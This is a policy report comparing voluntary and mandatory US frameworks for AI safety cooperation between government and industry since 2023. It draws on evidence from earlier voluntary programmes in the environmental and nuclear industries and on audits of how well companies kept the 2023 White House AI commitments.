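# Voluntary and mandatory frameworks for AI safety partnerships between government and industry: the trade-offs and the record since 2023

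## Voluntary and mandatory ways for a government to deal with AI developers

A government has four main ways to get AI companies to take safety measures: ask for a public promise, negotiate an agreement, attach conditions to what it buys, or pass a law. Since 2023 the US federal government has relied mostly on promises and agreements, has increasingly used purchasing conditions, and has required very little by law. The companies concerned are frontier developers, firms that train AI models among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

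The duty to give the government access to a model before release can illustrate all four. Officials want this access because some models can find ways into computer networks or might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and a developer can add safeguards more easily before the public has the model. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can examine dangerous capabilities thoroughly. Subscribers cannot get these versions, so the government needs developers' cooperation to test models this way.

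### Four instruments applied to one duty

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge to give access | Companies that sign, in honour only | The company, and anyone it lets in | Bad publicity |
| Testing agreement on the terms of access | The company and the agency that negotiated it | The agency, which runs the tests | The agency loses access; the company loses goodwill |
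| Procurement condition that requires or favours access | Companies that want federal business, and often their suppliers | The officials who award and manage the contract | A lost bid, a terminated contract, sometimes a lawsuit |
| Binding rule that orders access | Every developer within the legal definition, willing or not | The authority that the law names | A penalty or a bar on release, if the authority acts |

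The federal government began with voluntary commitments, which are public promises of safety measures that no law requires. Seven companies made the first set on 21 July 2023, the date of the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The administration said in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow, so it did not present the commitments as sufficient.

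The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. (President Trump told agencies that day to call AI "super intelligence".) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A dedicated team and a board committee within each company do most of the checking. An outside auditor also checks, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government appoints no common auditor and the text specifies no single test method. The signatories agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

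Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its four layers of control do not include government access, so a company could carry out all four and still show officials nothing before a release. A pledge also does not apply to companies that do not sign it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House event but did not sign, although Microsoft lets the government test its models under a separate agreement.

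Testing agreements give officials access to the models themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department. Each memorandum set up access to the company's major new models before and after their public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Such memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but by May 2026 the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased.

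The terms change with the administration. Officials renegotiated both agreements under Trump, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "ongoing" under updated memoranda. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes two other limits of the earlier agreements, which made no provision for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

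In June 2026 Trump built on the same approach with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", selected organisations that get the model early. A developer that declines breaks no law, and the Congressional Research Service listed refusals by major developers among the order's possible gaps. Officials agreed the detailed terms with companies in August but did not plan to publish them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the terms were still unpublished in September.

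No federal statute requires AI developers to give the government access to their models before release. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026, would require it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first release and again after substantial modifications, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

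It is hard to say whether anything like it will pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Trump can still veto the bills they pass.

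### Why the two words mark the ends of a scale

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" describe whether the law requires something, but companies respond to what they expect to gain or lose. A company may therefore take a voluntary commitment more seriously when a large customer expects it to comply than a legal requirement that nobody enforces.

Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, asked why OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed Executive Order 14409, which cannot compel them. She answered that companies that take part get to help write the terms, and that accepting a voluntary regime is also the best argument against a compulsory one. The second motive is an effect of regulatory threat, the prospect of a binding rule that leads companies to act first. Another reason she gave is that the big developers already supply the government and want more of its business. They had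 also recently watched a contract dispute with Anthropic grow into a government-wide order to stop using that company's technology, which a court temporarily blocked. These explanations are inferences about motives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that Executive Order 14409 "gets the balance right", and he may have welcomed it for that reason.

A pledge becomes enforceable when an agency writes it into a contract, because the agency can then stop paying a company that breaks it. Voluntary guidance can also gain force inside government without a statute that makes it compulsory, as Liu (2026) traced in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* for NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework. Officials first reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days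 to report how they were applying it, and those that did poorly risked cuts to their technology budget requests. Government contracts then spread the framework to private firms, but it remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

Liu contrasted this with the failure of the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. President Obama's administration published it in 2012 as a voluntary code and meant to make it law, but the draft act of 2015 found no sponsor in Congress. Liu's explanation is that the government controlled the agencies and could set terms for contractors, but it was not Facebook's customer and had no comparable power over it. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation fits AI developers fairly well because many of them sell to the government. It suggests that a developer with no federal customers would be the hardest to influence.

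Mandatory duties can weaken too. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, a developer could go ahead if the government failed to finish its review on time. If the National Security Agency had too few qualified testers to meet the deadline, the duty would in practice be only a waiting period. Duties that rest on an executive order are even easier to undo, because the next president can cancel them. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

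The Accord's signatories treated its voluntary status as possibly temporary. Its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### How the federal government buys

Federal agencies buy goods and services mainly under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which individual agencies supplement with their own rules. A competitive purchase starts with a solicitation, which describes what the agency needs and invites offers. It also lists the evaluation factors, the criteria officials will use to compare offers, such as technical quality and price. Before signing, the contracting officer (the official with authority to commit the government) must also make a responsibility determination, a judgment of whether the company is fit to be hired. Clauses in the signed contract then set out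 the company's obligations.

An agency could bring in pre-release access at any of these points. It could make access a pass/fail condition, so that a company whose model had skipped government testing could not win. Or it could let every company bid and give a better rating to those that took part. Tillipman thinks the rating advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies adjust before anyone announces a requirement, and that it can later become a condition. A contracting officer might also count participation towards a company's fitness where it bears on security or performance. Tillipman described these options three weeks after Trump signed the order, before the review had any detailed terms.

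Contract clauses carry the most severe consequences, since an agency can terminate the contract of a company that breaks them. A company that falsely certifies compliance may also be sued under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Main contractors therefore tend to pass their obligations down to their suppliers. As a result, an AI developer may have to meet federal conditions without signing a federal contract, because a cloud company or software firm that builds on its model has signed one. Procurement rules do not directly apply to purely commercial sales.

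### The federal bodies involved

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, runs the testing agreements. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. It also helps write guidance, such as the ten voluntary practices for handling AI incidents described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The office appears on that October 2026 document under another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

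Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models are "covered frontier models" to which the voluntary review applies. The director bases this decision on a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, reviews agencies' spending plans and turns presidential policy into instructions for government buyers. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against ideological bias in the AI models that the government uses, a step listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). OMB followed with a memo on "Unbiased AI Principles". The Energy Department then, as Tillipman recounts, told its contracting officers to put a matching clause into contracts and made compliance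 material to award and payment, all without a new statute.

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other agencies and runs USAi, a platform where they test and adopt AI systems. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support the platform's evaluations, which meant the government's testers would work more closely with its buyers.

The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, is itself a major customer. In May 2026 it reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026).

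A newer body may change this division of labour. On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days to make recommendations and is considering mandatory incident reporting for developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

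### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more companies join them.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **May 2024:** AI companies make safety pledges at a summit in Seoul.
- **26 July 2024:** Apple joins the White House commitments.
- **29 August 2024:** The government announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
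- **20 January 2025:** Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **July 2025:** Trump signs the order on ideological bias in federal AI.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a state law on frontier AI.
- **March 2026:** The White House publishes a framework for national AI legislation.
- **May 2026:** The Defense Department announces its agreements with eight AI companies.
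- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **4 August 2026:** Companies agree to the unpublished review framework.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the Accord.
- **4 October 2026:** Trump sets up the Super Intelligence Force.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress.
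- **10 November 2026:** Gottheimer and Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- **3 December 2026:** Officials and signatories set dates for carrying out the Accord.

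## What voluntary programmes in other industries had shown before 2023

US agencies and trade associations were asking companies to take voluntary safety measures long before AI became a concern. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* counted 42 voluntary initiatives that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and industry associations had developed since 1988, with more than 7,000 participants by 1998. The most useful research concerns pollution, because federal law makes factories report their toxic releases every year and outsiders can compare those figures with what companies promised.

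### Why a company might keep a promise that no law enforces

Economists have mostly explained voluntary agreements by the threat of regulation. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a legislature might pass a law. The company compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law (its cost multiplied by its chance of passing). If a law would cost $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the company should accept any agreement that costs less than $30 million. If the chance is only 5%, it should refuse anything above $5 million, so the regulator can get only a weaker agreement.

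The regulator can gain from an agreement too, because it gets something certain in place of a law that may never pass. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) also notes that agreements can save administrative costs and let companies choose cheaper methods.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies can head off a law because people who want one have to organise and lobby for it, which takes time and money. A company can therefore clean up just enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on toxic releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut releases when membership rose. If they are right, a voluntary measure can bring an improvement and still leave the public with less protection than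 a law would have given.

All of this assumes that a law could realistically pass. Lyon (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that officials may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has blocked something stronger, such as a tax. Companies then get technical help and good publicity, and face little pressure.

### A decision rule, with numbers

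A simple rule puts these motives together. It is an illustration and does not come from the studies above. A company keeps a promise that costs *c* when

*c* < *g* + *pL* + *qR*

- *g* is the reward from government business. Federal security reviews such as FedRAMP for cloud services and CMMC for defence suppliers work partly through this term.
- *p* is the chance that someone sees a breach, and *L* is what the company then loses.
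- *q* is how far the company lowers the chance of a binding rule by keeping its promise, and *R* is what that rule would cost it.

Suppose a company has promised to let outsiders test its models, at a cost of $20 million a year. It expects $5 million in extra profit from government customers. A breach has a 10% chance of coming to light and would cost $50 million in lost sales. Keeping the promise lowers the chance of a binding rule by 2 percentage points, and the rule would cost the company $300 million. The table shows this case and four variations, in millions of dollars.

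| Case | *g* | *pL* | *qR* | Total | Keeps the $20 million promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | No |
| Outside checks raise the chance of detection to 30% | 5 | 15 | 6 | 26 | Yes |
| Government business is worth twice as much | 10 | 5 | 6 | 21 | Yes, narrowly |
| Congress will certainly not act | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | No |
| The company's conduct moves the chance of a rule by 10 points | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 | Yes |

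The *qR* term creates an incentive to free ride, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. Every company gains when Congress drops a rule, including companies that did nothing to prevent it. If ten identical companies in the starting case all keep the promise, the chance of a rule falls by 20 percentage points, which is worth $60 million to each of them. Adding the $10 million from *g* and *pL* and subtracting the $20 million cost leaves each company $50 million better off than if nobody had kept the promise. But a company that breaks its promise while the other nine keep theirs saves $20 million and gives up only $16 million, so it ends up $54 million better off instead of $50 million. All ten have the same incentive, and if they all break the promise, each loses the $50 million gain.

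Some voluntary programmes can survive free riding. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint emissions target to avoid a tax, and finds that a group of firms still has reason to take part when others do not. If the group is only just large enough to meet the target, one more departure would bring on the tax, so each remaining firm has a strong reason to stay. The other firms avoid the tax without helping to meet the target.

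### The missing comparison group

Companies that join a voluntary programme usually differ from those that stay out, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. Some may join for the publicity when they were going to cut pollution anyway, which makes the programme look more effective than it is. Others may join because they find pollution hard to cut and want advice or a better image, which makes it look less effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, pointed out that researchers cannot know in advance which bias will be larger. Researchers need a comparison group of similar plants whose owners stayed out for reasons unrelated to the plants' pollution.

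If fear of a law makes every company clean up, members and non-members improve together, so even a good comparison group will not reveal that success.

### The EPA's 33/50 programme

The EPA launched its 33/50 programme in 1991. Companies pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA offered them little in return. Innes and Sam (2008) quoted the agency's assurance that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement and companies that declined would get no special scrutiny. A later EPA programme, Performance Track, did offer rewards, including less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

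Releases of the 17 chemicals fell, but it is unclear how much of the fall the programme caused. Cuts that companies made between 1988 and 1991, before the programme existed, counted towards the target. Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies were phasing them out under other rules.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participants cut their releases more than non-participants did but fell short of the programme's overall goals. Vidovic and Khanna, in *Re-evaluating the success of the EPA's 33/50 program*, used data from 1991 to 1995 on individual facilities owned by participating companies. Within a company, the dirtier facilities were more likely to take part. Emissions fell, but Vidovic and Khanna found that participation had not caused the fall.

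*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used data on individual facilities but reached the opposite conclusion. From 1988 to 1995, participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants, though the effect shrank when the analysis used company-level records of who took part. (Madhu Khanna worked on the two favourable studies and Neha Khanna on the sceptical one.) The studies covered different years, which may explain some of the disagreement. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) described two camps that argue "with equal conviction". The 33/50 programme is poor evidence for either, because any effect was small enough to appear or vanish with the choice of data.

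### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The evidence on Responsible Care is worse for voluntary programmes. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, created it in 1989, a few years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash, who surveyed industry codes like this one, found that trade associations impose them only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot be trusted.

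Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included six codes and more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but set no limits on pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) observed that a company could meet the pollution-prevention code by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

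King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, by following 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. The companies that joined the programme were larger and better known than those that didn't. They also polluted more for their size than others in the same line of business, and by this relative measure they improved more slowly.

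The slower improvement is uncertain because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That method estimates the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. Their data therefore provide no evidence that Responsible Care helped, but they do not firmly establish that it did harm.

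The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members cut theirs faster than before, while members continued at the same pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it helped reduce non-members' emissions, a benefit that would look like failure in a comparison of members with non-members.

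In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection more directly. They looked for factors that make a company more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being measured. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nothing had changed there.

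Using data from 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that participation in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because the method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. A draft of the study, which used a smaller sample, found no statistically significant average effect on pollution per employee, so neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

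Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, named two problems besides free riding that might explain why members do worse. One is adverse selection, in which the worst performers join because they have the most to gain from a good label. The other is moral hazard, in which a company relaxes once it has the label because nobody checks. King and Lenox compared membership to insurance because, after an accident, a company could point to Responsible Care as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

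These findings apply to the programme in its early form. In 2005 it began to require independent certification of every participant. A later study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, examines that change.

### Promises under close inspection

Government inspectors can supply some of the scrutiny that Responsible Care lacked. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to do so, which suggests that voluntary programmes may not reform the worst companies.

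Short and Toffel also found that facilities kept their commitments more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. This need not contradict the theory of regulatory threat, which concerns a law that might one day bind a whole industry. A facility that expects a penalty of its own may promise whatever will make the penalty go away. Inspection works differently because it raises *p* and gives a company some assurance that its competitors are not cheating.

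Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reported that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best under a strong regulatory threat. Segerson added that threats raise problems that financial rewards do not. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### Nuclear power and INPO

People who defend self-regulation usually cite the nuclear industry. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO inspects plants with teams that include staff from other utilities. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision on them. Ellis, a former head of the institute, listed numerical grades, confidential reports and an exclusive focus on nuclear safety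 among the reasons it works.

Poor grades have consequences. Every year INPO shows chief executives a ranking of the plants from best to worst in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The grades also affect insurance premiums, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown, according to slides by Wallace published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, but a review by senior executives left it with more authority. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

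Few industries could copy this easily. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* explains that the utilities believed an accident at any one plant would hurt them all, and Rees took the title of the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that belief. They had a financial reason to think so, because the Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

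King and Lenox pointed to other advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. It dealt with fewer companies, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. It also had the NRC's backing. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Wolak and Taylor argue that changes in the electricity industry have since created new conflicts between public safety and the finances of the companies that run the plants.

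The evidence for INPO's success is also weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care, because all the utilities joined and researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979. INPO may be responsible, but federal regulation also became stricter after the accident. When the White House commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman Bill Reilly wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

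### How far AI developers meet the conditions

Andrew King, who co-wrote the first Responsible Care study, later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes face outside pressure, either from campaigning groups or from the threat of regulation. They also have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum where members can change the rules. The nuclear case suggests that it also helps to have a small membership whose members are harmed by one another's failures.

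AI developers most resemble the companies in these earlier programmes in how few they are. Only a handful train the most capable models, so each can noticeably change the chance that Congress acts, as in the last row of the table above. They can also negotiate rules with officials, and settled the terms of the 2026 federal review that way. But they compete much harder than regulated utilities did, and a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not. No law makes them share the cost of a rival's accident. A scandal at one company might damage them all, or it might only send that company's customers to its competitors.

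Outside pressure on AI companies has been uneven. The federal government is a large customer and can reward good conduct, but no federal AI regulator has powers like the NRC's to shut down an unsafe operation. The checks are also weaker than INPO's. Government testers see models under agreements that a company can leave, and the signatories of the 2026 Accord hire their own auditors, who share no single test method. INPO itself grades every plant in the country, so executives can see which plants do worst.

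The largest gap may be in public data. The law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and without those reports researchers could not have found that the programme was not working. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI was one of them in July 2023, when no federal law required developers to report on the safety of their models. Anyone checking whether developers kept their promises had to rely largely on what they chose to publish.

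## 2023: the White House commitments and how far companies kept them

The seven companies that came to the White House in July 2023 promised to publish some of what outsiders could not see, including the results of safety tests. That was one of eight commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces in full:

1. Test new models by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and use outside experts as well as staff. The tests should cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and social harms such as bias.
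2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from outside attackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report problems, for example through a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to tell when AI has made a picture, video or recording.
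6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on social risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Use advanced AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand and benefit from it.

Some of the commitments are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report with its new model, but outsiders cannot see how it guards its weights. A promise to work "to proactively manage the risks of AI" could cover almost any activity. The text sets no deadlines, no minimum amount of testing, and no required response when a test goes badly. A company could therefore find a serious danger in its model and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

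### Three rounds of signing and a change of scope

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the commitments. Under the July text, any commitment that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model about as capable as GPT-4 and skip the red-teaming and the report without breaking the commitments. The wording is also unclear about whether the threshold stayed at the level of July 2023 or rose with each new release.

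Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. This was a sensible change, because few of the newcomers looked likely to overtake GPT-4 and the July wording would have committed them to almost nothing.

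The September text was looser in other ways. Companies had different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, and they agreed to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company could therefore decide for itself that a danger was not relevant. Apple became the sixteenth and last signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

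### What people expected of the commitments

Officials presented the commitments as temporary. In September 2023 the White House called them a "bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No federal regulation of that kind has followed, so on a plain reading the commitments still apply in December 2026. The text is unclear on whether a state law, such as California's SB 53, would end them.

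Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that policymakers around the world were considering new laws for highly capable AI and that the commitments would contribute concrete practices to that discussion. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, left open whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or get in its way. Maxwell and colleagues had described the second outcome in their work on pollution.

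Critics mostly objected that nobody could enforce the promises. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that the United States was still relying on voluntary measures while the European Union was about to pass a comprehensive law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group, said in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that voluntary commitments were not enough for large technology companies, and asked Congress and regulators for enforceable rules.

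New York University's Stern School of Business argued that the companies surely tested their products already, so the only new part of the testing commitment was the use of outside testers. If that is right, a company could keep much of its promise by carrying on as before.

### The first checks, after one year

Journalists were the first to try to check what the companies had done. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, rewards for outside reports and public reporting. Her evidence consisted largely of the companies' own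 short answers.

*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published by the AI news site Transformer, relied more on outside observers. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. His main example was bug bounties. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes that arguably satisfied the wording but did not pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

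Transformer also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, although the commitments list that danger. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be an early step towards self-replication. OpenAI reportedly rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. That is worrying if true, but hard to call a breach, because the commitments did not specify how long testing should take.

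Several people told Transformer that the commitments had been a good first step, because they were quicker than legislation and let policymakers see how possible rules worked in practice. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought external assessments "with teeth" would eventually be necessary.

### Turning eight commitments into 30 questions

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. A company earned a point for each indicator if, by 31 December 2024, it had published enough evidence to show that it had done what the wording described.

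The researchers collected each company's technical reports, policies, blog posts and model cards (documents that describe a model and its intended uses). They then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed, and read the results. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

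Two members of the team scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. Two people answering "yes" or "no" by coin flip would agree on about half the items, so 75.6% is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in what companies published.

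The commitment to protect model weights shows how the method worked. It became three indicators:

| Wording of the commitment | What earned a point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls for the weights themselves; general cloud security did not count | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Set up "a robust insider threat detection program" | A programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
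| Limit access to "those whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to weights; limits on access to data or code did not count | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Wang and colleagues applied these tests strictly. Cohere had stated that only employees who needed it could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but it earned nothing because the statement did not mention weights. IBM sold security services of this kind but also earned nothing, because it did not disclose that it used them in training its own models. Even Anthropic did not get the point for limiting access, because its policy discussed access controls without specifically applying them to weights.

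The companies in the table earned eight of a possible 48 points for weight security, which gives the study's headline average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The study's detailed score table has a higher average of 23%, with ten companies at zero, because Wang and colleagues gave Palantir all three points by default there, since to their knowledge it was not a frontier developer. Leaving Palantir out gives 18%, so the choice makes little difference to the finding.

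### The scores

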